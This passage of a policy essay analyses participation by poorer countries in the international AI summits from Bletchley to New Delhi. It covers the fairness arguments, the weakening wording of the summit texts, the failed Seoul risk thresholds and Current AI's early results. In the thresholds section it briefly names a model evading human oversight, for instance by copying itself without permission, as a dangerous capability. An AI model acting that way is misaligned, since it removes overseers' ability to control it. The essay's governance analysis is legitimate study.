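The change may also harm LMICs. Abungu and colleagues worried in 2023 about what would happen if Global South countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development. In climate negotiations, the belief that cutting emissions would hinder growth had affected what countries were willing to agree to. India's presentation of AI as a "development catalyst", in the words of ISAS, is close to the view that worried them. A government that sees advanced AI mainly as a route to growth has less reason to ask for limits on it, including limits that would protect its own people.

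### Fairness and results

The most systematic case for wider participation predates Bletchley. Adan (2023) wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. She accepted that rich countries had reasons to talk among themselves, such as that small groups reach agreement more easily, but thought they underestimated five arguments for inclusion.

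- **Future participation:** AI capabilities spread, so rules that cover only today's leading countries will probably fail. One country that let someone publish a tool for designing biological weapons could endanger all the others.
- **Commitment:** countries that help to shape an agreement early are more likely to stay committed to it, and early agreements may otherwise contain terms that put them off joining.
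- **Rival coalitions:** if Western governments leave countries out, China or others may bring them together instead.
- **Expertise:** Global South countries have technical and policy specialists, and experience of problems that are rarer in rich countries.
- **Ethics:** AI products affect people everywhere, so it is wrong to exclude most of the world's countries from decisions about them.

Only the ethical argument is about fairness. The others promise better results, and governments that care nothing for fairness could accept them.

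The two kinds of argument support inviting different countries. An organiser who wants results should invite the countries that can do the most good or harm. Abungu and colleagues name India and Singapore, and Singapore is a high-income country. Chad would rarely be invited for this reason, since it has no frontier developers and few data centres. But Chad has as strong a claim as India on grounds of fairness, because its people will be affected by the same products and have even less power over the companies that make them.

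The argument that leaving out poorer countries leads to worse results also rests on mixed evidence. Adan cites two international agreements that failed after major economies negotiated them without most other countries: the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Neither is a clear example, because opposition within rich countries was a major cause of both failures. France's withdrawal in 1998 ended the investment talks, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

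Her warning about rival coalitions seems better supported. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), around 40 states, mostly from the Global South, took part in workshops of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and representatives of about 100 joined a related group on AI capacity-building. However, China announced the initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before Bletchley, so the guest list there cannot have been the main reason for it. China also signed the New Delhi declaration, so the coalitions are not entirely separate.

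The fairness argument does not depend on such predictions, but it is vague about what countries are owed. AI affects almost everyone, and eight billion people cannot negotiate a text. "A say" could mean a vote, a place on a working group or a chance to comment online. Governments also routinely make domestic laws that affect foreigners who have no vote. If Congress required American companies to test their models, this would affect people in Kenya, but hardly anyone would argue that Kenyans should vote on the bill.

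The summits are different because their hosts claim broad international support for them. A government that announces an agreement among countries "from across the globe" is relying on the rest of the world for authority, so it is reasonable to ask whether the rest of the world had a part in the agreement. This criticism would apply less to a meeting presented only as a bargain among AI powers, though the people affected by the bargain could still object to its terms.

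*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions fairness but suggests that the strongest argument for wider involvement is perhaps effectiveness, since AI, like climate change and pandemics, requires global cooperation. It then questions whether "we, the peoples" can govern AI at all. If they cannot, distributing seats more fairly will achieve less than either side hopes.

### Whose voice a government carries

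Many of the critics want "voice" for poorer countries, but they use the word for several different things. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a voice in governance from having access to the technology. Most of what India promoted in New Delhi was about access. Cheaper computing power would help a country that lacks it, but would not necessarily give that country any say in how companies build or test their models.

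"Voice" is also ambiguous about who is speaking. On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised it with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, Cantwell-Corn quotes the letter's central complaint that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised". The signatories wanted these people to have an "equal seat at the table".

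The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the International Trade Union Confederation and the largest American trade union federation. Their examples were people an algorithm fires or unfairly profiles for a loan because of their identity or postcode. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive policing and small businesses squeezed out by large technology companies.

Counting countries cannot reveal this problem. If Britain had invited all 193 UN members and each had sent a digital minister, LMICs would have had their full two thirds of the places, but the letter's complaint would still have applied. Britain could also have satisfied many of the signatories by inviting British trade unions, without adding any countries.

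The New Delhi summit is good evidence that the two problems are separate. It had the highest LMIC share of any summit so far and was the first open to the general public. But Hickok and colleagues report that civil society groups could not attend on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. They write that governments had created space for these groups, but that its limits "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but leave it out of decisions.

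*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives further examples. The summit's dates coincided with Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. The organisers put the only all-women panel in the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Alanoca and Okolo still consider the agenda less Western-centric than before. This is compatible with their criticism, because a summit can give more attention to India and Brazil as countries while giving little to the Indians and Brazilians who disagree with their governments or with the companies investing there.

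Gupta particularly objects to the position of companies. He told the German broadcaster DW that the summit's design "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments". The summit had a roundtable for chief executives and a plenary for leaders, but nothing of similar standing for trade unions or human rights groups. Most of the best-known companies there were American, so a count of government delegations understates the American presence.

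Criticism can also be riskier for organisations from LMICs. According to Data Privacy Brasil, some hesitated to publish open letters because they feared problems with their visas or access to international meetings. Groups that need a visa for every summit have more to lose than those that can travel freely, and their silence could easily be mistaken for agreement.

A large LMIC is not a reliable spokesman for other countries either. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* observed that India was indirectly presenting itself as representative of the Global South. A year later, Brazil, which makes a similar claim, could not get a mention of the UN into India's text. Both are large democracies with sizeable technology sectors, and they signed agreements on AI and minerals that same week, yet they disagreed about something as basic as where AI governance should take place. Neither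 can be assumed to speak for a small country such as Tuvalu.

Small Pacific states show how much countries' needs can differ. Okolo and Raji describe countries that depend on tourism, are far from their markets and lack basic infrastructure. None yet has an AI governance framework, although Fiji plans to have one by 2027 and Papua New Guinea is drafting one. These governments may want help with regional rules and internet connections more than a charter on computing power. Okolo and Raji recommend that they work together, which would at least give them a spokesperson who shares their circumstances.

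### Did New Delhi repeat the pattern?

Assessments of the New Delhi summit differ partly because they use different criteria. Narayanan and Danish judged it mainly by its themes and by how many people from developing countries took part. They also saw a practical benefit in the UN holding a consultation on its Global Dialogue alongside the summit, since many representatives of poorer countries were already there and could join.

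Data Privacy Brasil examined the summit's procedures and commitments and concluded that it "largely reproduced patterns" from earlier summits. It found weak institutions, no binding promises and no formal way for civil society in the Global South to influence the text. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of digital rights groups, had written to the organisers beforehand to ask for one, without success. Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) criticised the summit series more broadly, calling the engagement of affected communities "woefully absent from the start".

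According to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, Marília Maciel credits India with broadening the debate but criticises the follow-through, arguing that many of its priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives. She also thinks the summit largely sidelined the UN's work, which is true of the declaration but not of the consultation on the sidelines. Research ICT Africa also regretted that no new coalition of middle powers came out of New Delhi.

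Several of these assessments share authors or sources, so there are fewer critics than there appear to be. Okolo co-wrote three of the works discussed here and spoke to *Scientific American* for another. Adan also wrote or co-wrote three. Dias's main interviewee was the director of Data Privacy Brasil, and Sinha and Gupta drew on the same organisation's work. The critics are well informed, and overlap is normal in a small field, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

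A new host is unlikely to end this criticism. Hickok and colleagues fear that participation from the Global Majority will drop when the summit moves to Geneva. Alanoca and Okolo want organisers to help participants with visa problems and with prices in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. Narayanan and Danish propose holding the third UN Dialogue in the Global South, since the first two are in Geneva and New York.

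Opening a forum to every government has not ended the complaint either. The UN's first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, drew 163 delegations, including some from the Global South. At the meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement calling for stronger participation by Global South countries and objecting to the concentration of AI in a few companies, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*.

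## Whether wider participation weakens what is agreed

Very few countries and companies can build frontier AI. By late 2025, only 20 companies had signed the Seoul safety commitments for frontier developers. If those companies and a few governments agreed on how to test dangerous models, their agreement would cover most of the places such a model could come from. Adding a country with no frontier developers, such as Bhutan, would add almost nothing to that coverage. Defenders of small summits can therefore argue that the countries and companies building frontier AI should settle the rules first and let other countries join later.

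Small groups can also be quicker. The network of safety institutes first met six months after ten governments announced it in Seoul, while UN members took 17 months to appoint the scientific panel they had promised. A test result showing how a model could help someone make a weapon is also less likely to leak if it is shared with ten governments rather than 193.

### What theories of cooperation predict

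The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic reason to expect large groups to have trouble cooperating. When everyone benefits from a shared good, each member is tempted to leave others to provide it, and the temptation usually grows with the size of the group. In 2009 Moisés Naím, then editor of *Foreign Policy*, recommended "minilateralism", which means inviting the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem.

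Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that an agreement can be more ambitious if the keenest governments set the terms and others join later, because latecomers have to accept a standard that already exists. When everyone negotiates from the start, the least willing can pull the standard down.

Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that this trade-off between breadth and depth exists only when every member must adopt the same policy. Where countries can take on different obligations, admitting a reluctant one need not weaken what the others do. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is an example. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987. Its negotiators gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and the parties later added a fund to help them pay. Every UN member has since joined, and the parties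 have tightened the controls several times.

The ozone treaty had advantages that AI declarations lack, including trade restrictions that gave outsiders a reason to join. But it shows that a broad agreement need not be weak. The AI summits have mostly used a single text that every signatory endorses on the same terms. Under Gilligan's argument, wider participation can still weaken agreements of this kind.

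### What the verbs commit governments to

None of the summit texts is binding, so they differ mainly in their verbs and deadlines. The table leaves out the European Union and other organisations.

| Text | Countries | Main operative words | Deadline for new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement (2023) | 10 | Governments "will plan to" collaborate on tests and "work towards shared methodologies" | None |
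| Seoul leaders' declaration (2024) | 10 | "Strive to promote" cooperation on safety research | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | 27 | "Plan to collaborate" on thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement (2025) | 58 | "Note" earlier safety commitments; "reaffirmed" support for the UN panel and dialogue | None |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 90 | "Take note of" voluntary initiatives | None |

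The Bletchley testing statement is weaker than its reputation suggests. It is a chair's statement, which Britain issued as a summary of what the participants had agreed. In the UK government's version, governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", "explore" staff exchanges and develop shared standards "in due course". The firmest action in it was Britain's launch of its own AI Safety Institute.

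UK government press releases made the summit texts sound stronger. At Bletchley, governments stated that they "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outside experts test frontier models, but the UK government announced that they had "agreed" they had such a role. After Seoul, it announced that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks", although the ministers had written only that they "plan to".

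At Seoul, the ministers of 27 countries made a more specific promise than the leaders of ten countries did in their two texts. In the full texts, published together by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the ministers named a date by which they hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds. The leaders stated a "shared ambition" to build a network and listed steps that it "may include". Leaders often keep to general language and leave the details to ministers, so the difference may be due to rank rather than the number of countries. Still, having 27 countries in the agreement did not prevent a fairly specific plan.

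The wording became softer after Seoul, as the number of signatories grew. In the New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments "take note" six times. The main thing they say they will do themselves is "work to foster shared understanding". This fits the theory that wider participation weakens agreements, but some other change between 2024 and 2026 could also explain the softer wording.

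Stronger wording also did not reliably lead to results. The leaders stated only a vague ambition, but it led to a working network, while the ministers' plan to set thresholds by a fixed date failed. The UN did create the panel and dialogue that governments supported in the Paris text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada. But that support repeated an earlier UN pledge, so the Paris text probably did little to bring them about.

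### What happened to the Seoul thresholds

The ministers in Seoul planned the thresholds for two kinds of dangerous capability. A model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how working groups at the OECD and the non-profit Safe AI Forum asked for public input on thresholds and early warning signs. In January 2025, the Future Society and its partners urged participants in the coming Paris summit to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary commitments, but the summit ended without any.

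A year later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) found that nobody had yet issued a "single authoritative and universally accepted" set of risk thresholds. By then, companies had gone further and published frameworks in which reaching a certain capability triggers tighter security or a pause in deployment. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) found that their thresholds were still largely qualitative or defined by capabilities. Such a threshold may identify a worrying ability without giving the probability that it leads to harm.

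The companies made firmer promises in Seoul than any government did. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those levels. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories (40%) had failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised, including all three from China (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai). This happened even though the group was smaller than the 27 governments and made up entirely of organisations that work on AI.

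Wider participation is also a poor explanation for the governments' failure. All ten countries in the leaders' group had signed the ministers' statement, and they could have published thresholds as a group without waiting for Rwanda or Chile, but they do not appear to have done so. There is also no sign that low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) held up the work.

The task itself was probably a larger obstacle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) divides the job into defining thresholds and agreeing on how to respond to them. A government that publishes a threshold will face the question of what it would do if one of its own companies crossed it. That question is especially hard for the American government, and would still be hard in a small group made up only of AI powers.

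### Other causes of the weaker wording

American policy changed between Seoul and Paris. The Biden administration had issued an executive order on AI safety just before Bletchley, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, three weeks before the Paris summit. Britain also changed government, in July 2024, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after refusing to sign in Paris. Both countries would belong to almost any small group on frontier AI, so a meeting of ten in 2025 would have had much the same difficulty agreeing as a meeting of 60.

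The hosts' aims had changed too. France and India wanted AI companies to invest, and a host seeking that investment has little reason to press for limits that could delay the companies' models.

The early summits also agreed on little that wider participation could weaken. Governments at Bletchley set no penalties, inspections or dates for their work on testing, and their agreement to make further plans would have been hard to enforce. The American trade site MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with the New Delhi text's emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures". This fairly describes the change in tone, but the safety commitments companies made in Seoul were also voluntary.

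The American and British decisions are hard to explain by the number of signatories alone. Both governments refused a text signed by 58 countries in Paris, then endorsed one with 90 in New Delhi a year later. For the United States, the content is a better explanation, since the New Delhi text contained nothing on global governance.

New Delhi nevertheless provides some direct evidence of a trade-off. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* reports that officials stressed the new frameworks were voluntary, and that this approach was expected to attract more countries, "particularly from developing economies". The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* similarly presents the soft wording as a way to bridge the priorities of advanced AI economies and those of countries seeking access to the technology. India also waited a day for more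 signatures, which suggests that it valued a long list, and it probably accepted weaker wording to get one.

It is much less clear that developing countries needed the weaker wording. A binding charter on access to computing power would have placed the burden on countries with chips and money, not on those without them. Brazil wanted a stronger role for the UN, and the Group of 77 has asked for financing and technology transfer. Developing countries might well have resisted binding rules on safety, which could slow their own industries, but nobody proposed such rules to them. Rich governments had the most to lose from a firm text on access, so the weaker wording in New Delhi may have had more to do with keeping the United States involved than with including countries such as Bhutan.

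### What Paris and New Delhi produced

The best-funded result of the wider summits is Current AI, the public-interest platform launched in Paris. It makes grants for open AI tools and data, and its launch announcement, Current AI (2025), lists healthcare and linguistic diversity among its priorities. On the same day, ten countries adopted a charter on public-interest AI, according to Digital Policy Alert (*Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*). They were the platform's nine founding members (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) and Switzerland. Four of the ten are LMICs, a higher share than among the signatories of the Paris statement.

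At Current AI's launch, Fortune (2025) reported a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. In July 2026, 17 months later, commitments totalled a little over the initial $400 million, or about 16% of the target. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reported that the organisation had "just started spending". France had provided €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total. The other backers she names are the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce, all based in rich countries. The founding governments include India and African countries, but others seem to be supplying most of the money.

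Current AI released one early product, a map of open-source AI, around the start of July 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Open Source AI Gap Map* that the map describes 421 products in detail, including 85 models and 50 datasets, and leaves another 24,400 items uncategorised. A map like this could help a ministry in Nairobi find tools it can use without paying a foreign company. This is a modest result after a year and a half, but new foundations are often slow to make grants, and the money may yet produce more.

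Current AI also partly supports the case for small groups. Nine countries founded it, and the other Paris signatories did not have to join or pay. The large summit provided an occasion to launch it and a pool of governments to recruit from. Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria would probably not have been among the founders if only the ten countries from the Bletchley testing session had attended the Paris summit.

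India's results are harder to measure. Governments in New Delhi noted or recognised ten initiatives. Six are documents: a charter, two sets of principles, two playbooks and a guidance note. The other four need somebody to run them:

- the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying AI uses that have worked elsewhere
- the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks
- a network of institutions that use AI in science
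- a platform for sharing ways to use AI for social empowerment

The declaration gives none of them a budget, deadline or secretariat. Without a deadline, nobody can show that they are behind schedule. There is little public evidence of progress since February. The playbooks may still help governments with few specialists, because a finished document doesn't need continued funding. The platforms are at greater risk, because a collection of AI tools soon becomes outdated unless someone is paid to maintain it.

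Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* also describes two voluntary commitments on frontier AI, which the summit announced separately from the declaration. The Seoul summit also had one text for governments and another for companies. Separate texts let a host seek more from a few developers without asking 90 countries to agree, but the Seoul companies' record is a reason for caution.

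### Combining small groups with open forums

Several proposals would keep the speed of a small group while giving other countries a say in its work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines a US-led partnership of allies with international bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has joined. The partnership would suit sensitive development work. But many low- and middle-income countries would be suspicious of an AI version of the treaty, because the original allows five countries to keep weapons that it forbids to the others.

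In a milder version, small technical groups would draft methods or thresholds and report to a forum open to every state, such as the UN's Global Dialogue. Specialists could work in detail without 193 delegations in the room, and governments outside the group could still question the results. The ozone treaty works somewhat like this. A committee of 14 countries, seven developed and seven developing, oversees its fund and reports to all the parties.

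Much depends on who sits in the group and what it must report. The network of safety institutes has only one LMIC member, so asking it to report to the UN would let most LMICs comment only on a finished draft. The governance working group that Singh and Verdier co-chaired for Paris did not make its main review public. A useful rule would reserve seats for LMICs and require the group to publish everything that is not a security risk. The United States might then refuse to take part, because it opposes global governance of AI. The UN could not be very effective on frontier AI if the country with most of the developers ignored it, although António Guterres told the Paris summit that the UN offers an "inclusive, transparent and effective platform", according to the United Nations.

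Risk thresholds would be a good subject for a trial. The technical work is too detailed for a plenary, but a threshold that only ten governments had discussed would carry little authority elsewhere. Countries that use frontier models without developing them could also contribute knowledge, such as how a model behaves in Swahili or what a cyberattack would do to a hospital with no backup system.

Paying for small delegations is simpler. The UN already covers travel for up to five delegates from each of the least developed countries to regular sessions of the General Assembly. Sending two people from each of the 127 LMICs in the UN, at $5,000 per person, would cost about $1.3 million per summit, which is very little compared with the investment that hosts announce. The main objection is that travel may not be the real obstacle, since 163 delegations reached the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Travel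 money lets an official attend for two days but does not pay for a colleague to read drafts during the six months before. Funding a technical adviser, perhaps shared by several small states, might achieve more. The adviser should answer to those states and not to the host, because otherwise the host would be paying for advice on its own text.

Rotating hosts has already changed the agenda. When India hosted, it put access to AI resources first. But every other past or planned host is a high-income country. Reserving every second summit for a low- or middle-income country would correct that, but hosting is expensive, and a poorer host might depend on sponsorship from the companies whose products are discussed at the summit.

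Frequent changes of host also make it easy to drop unfinished work. Britain and South Korea left the thresholds to a French government that had other priorities, and no permanent staff were responsible for following them up. The G20 handles this problem with a "troika" of its previous, current and next hosts. For the Geneva summit in 2027, the troika would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. They could begin by publishing a list of governments' promises at earlier summits and what became of them.
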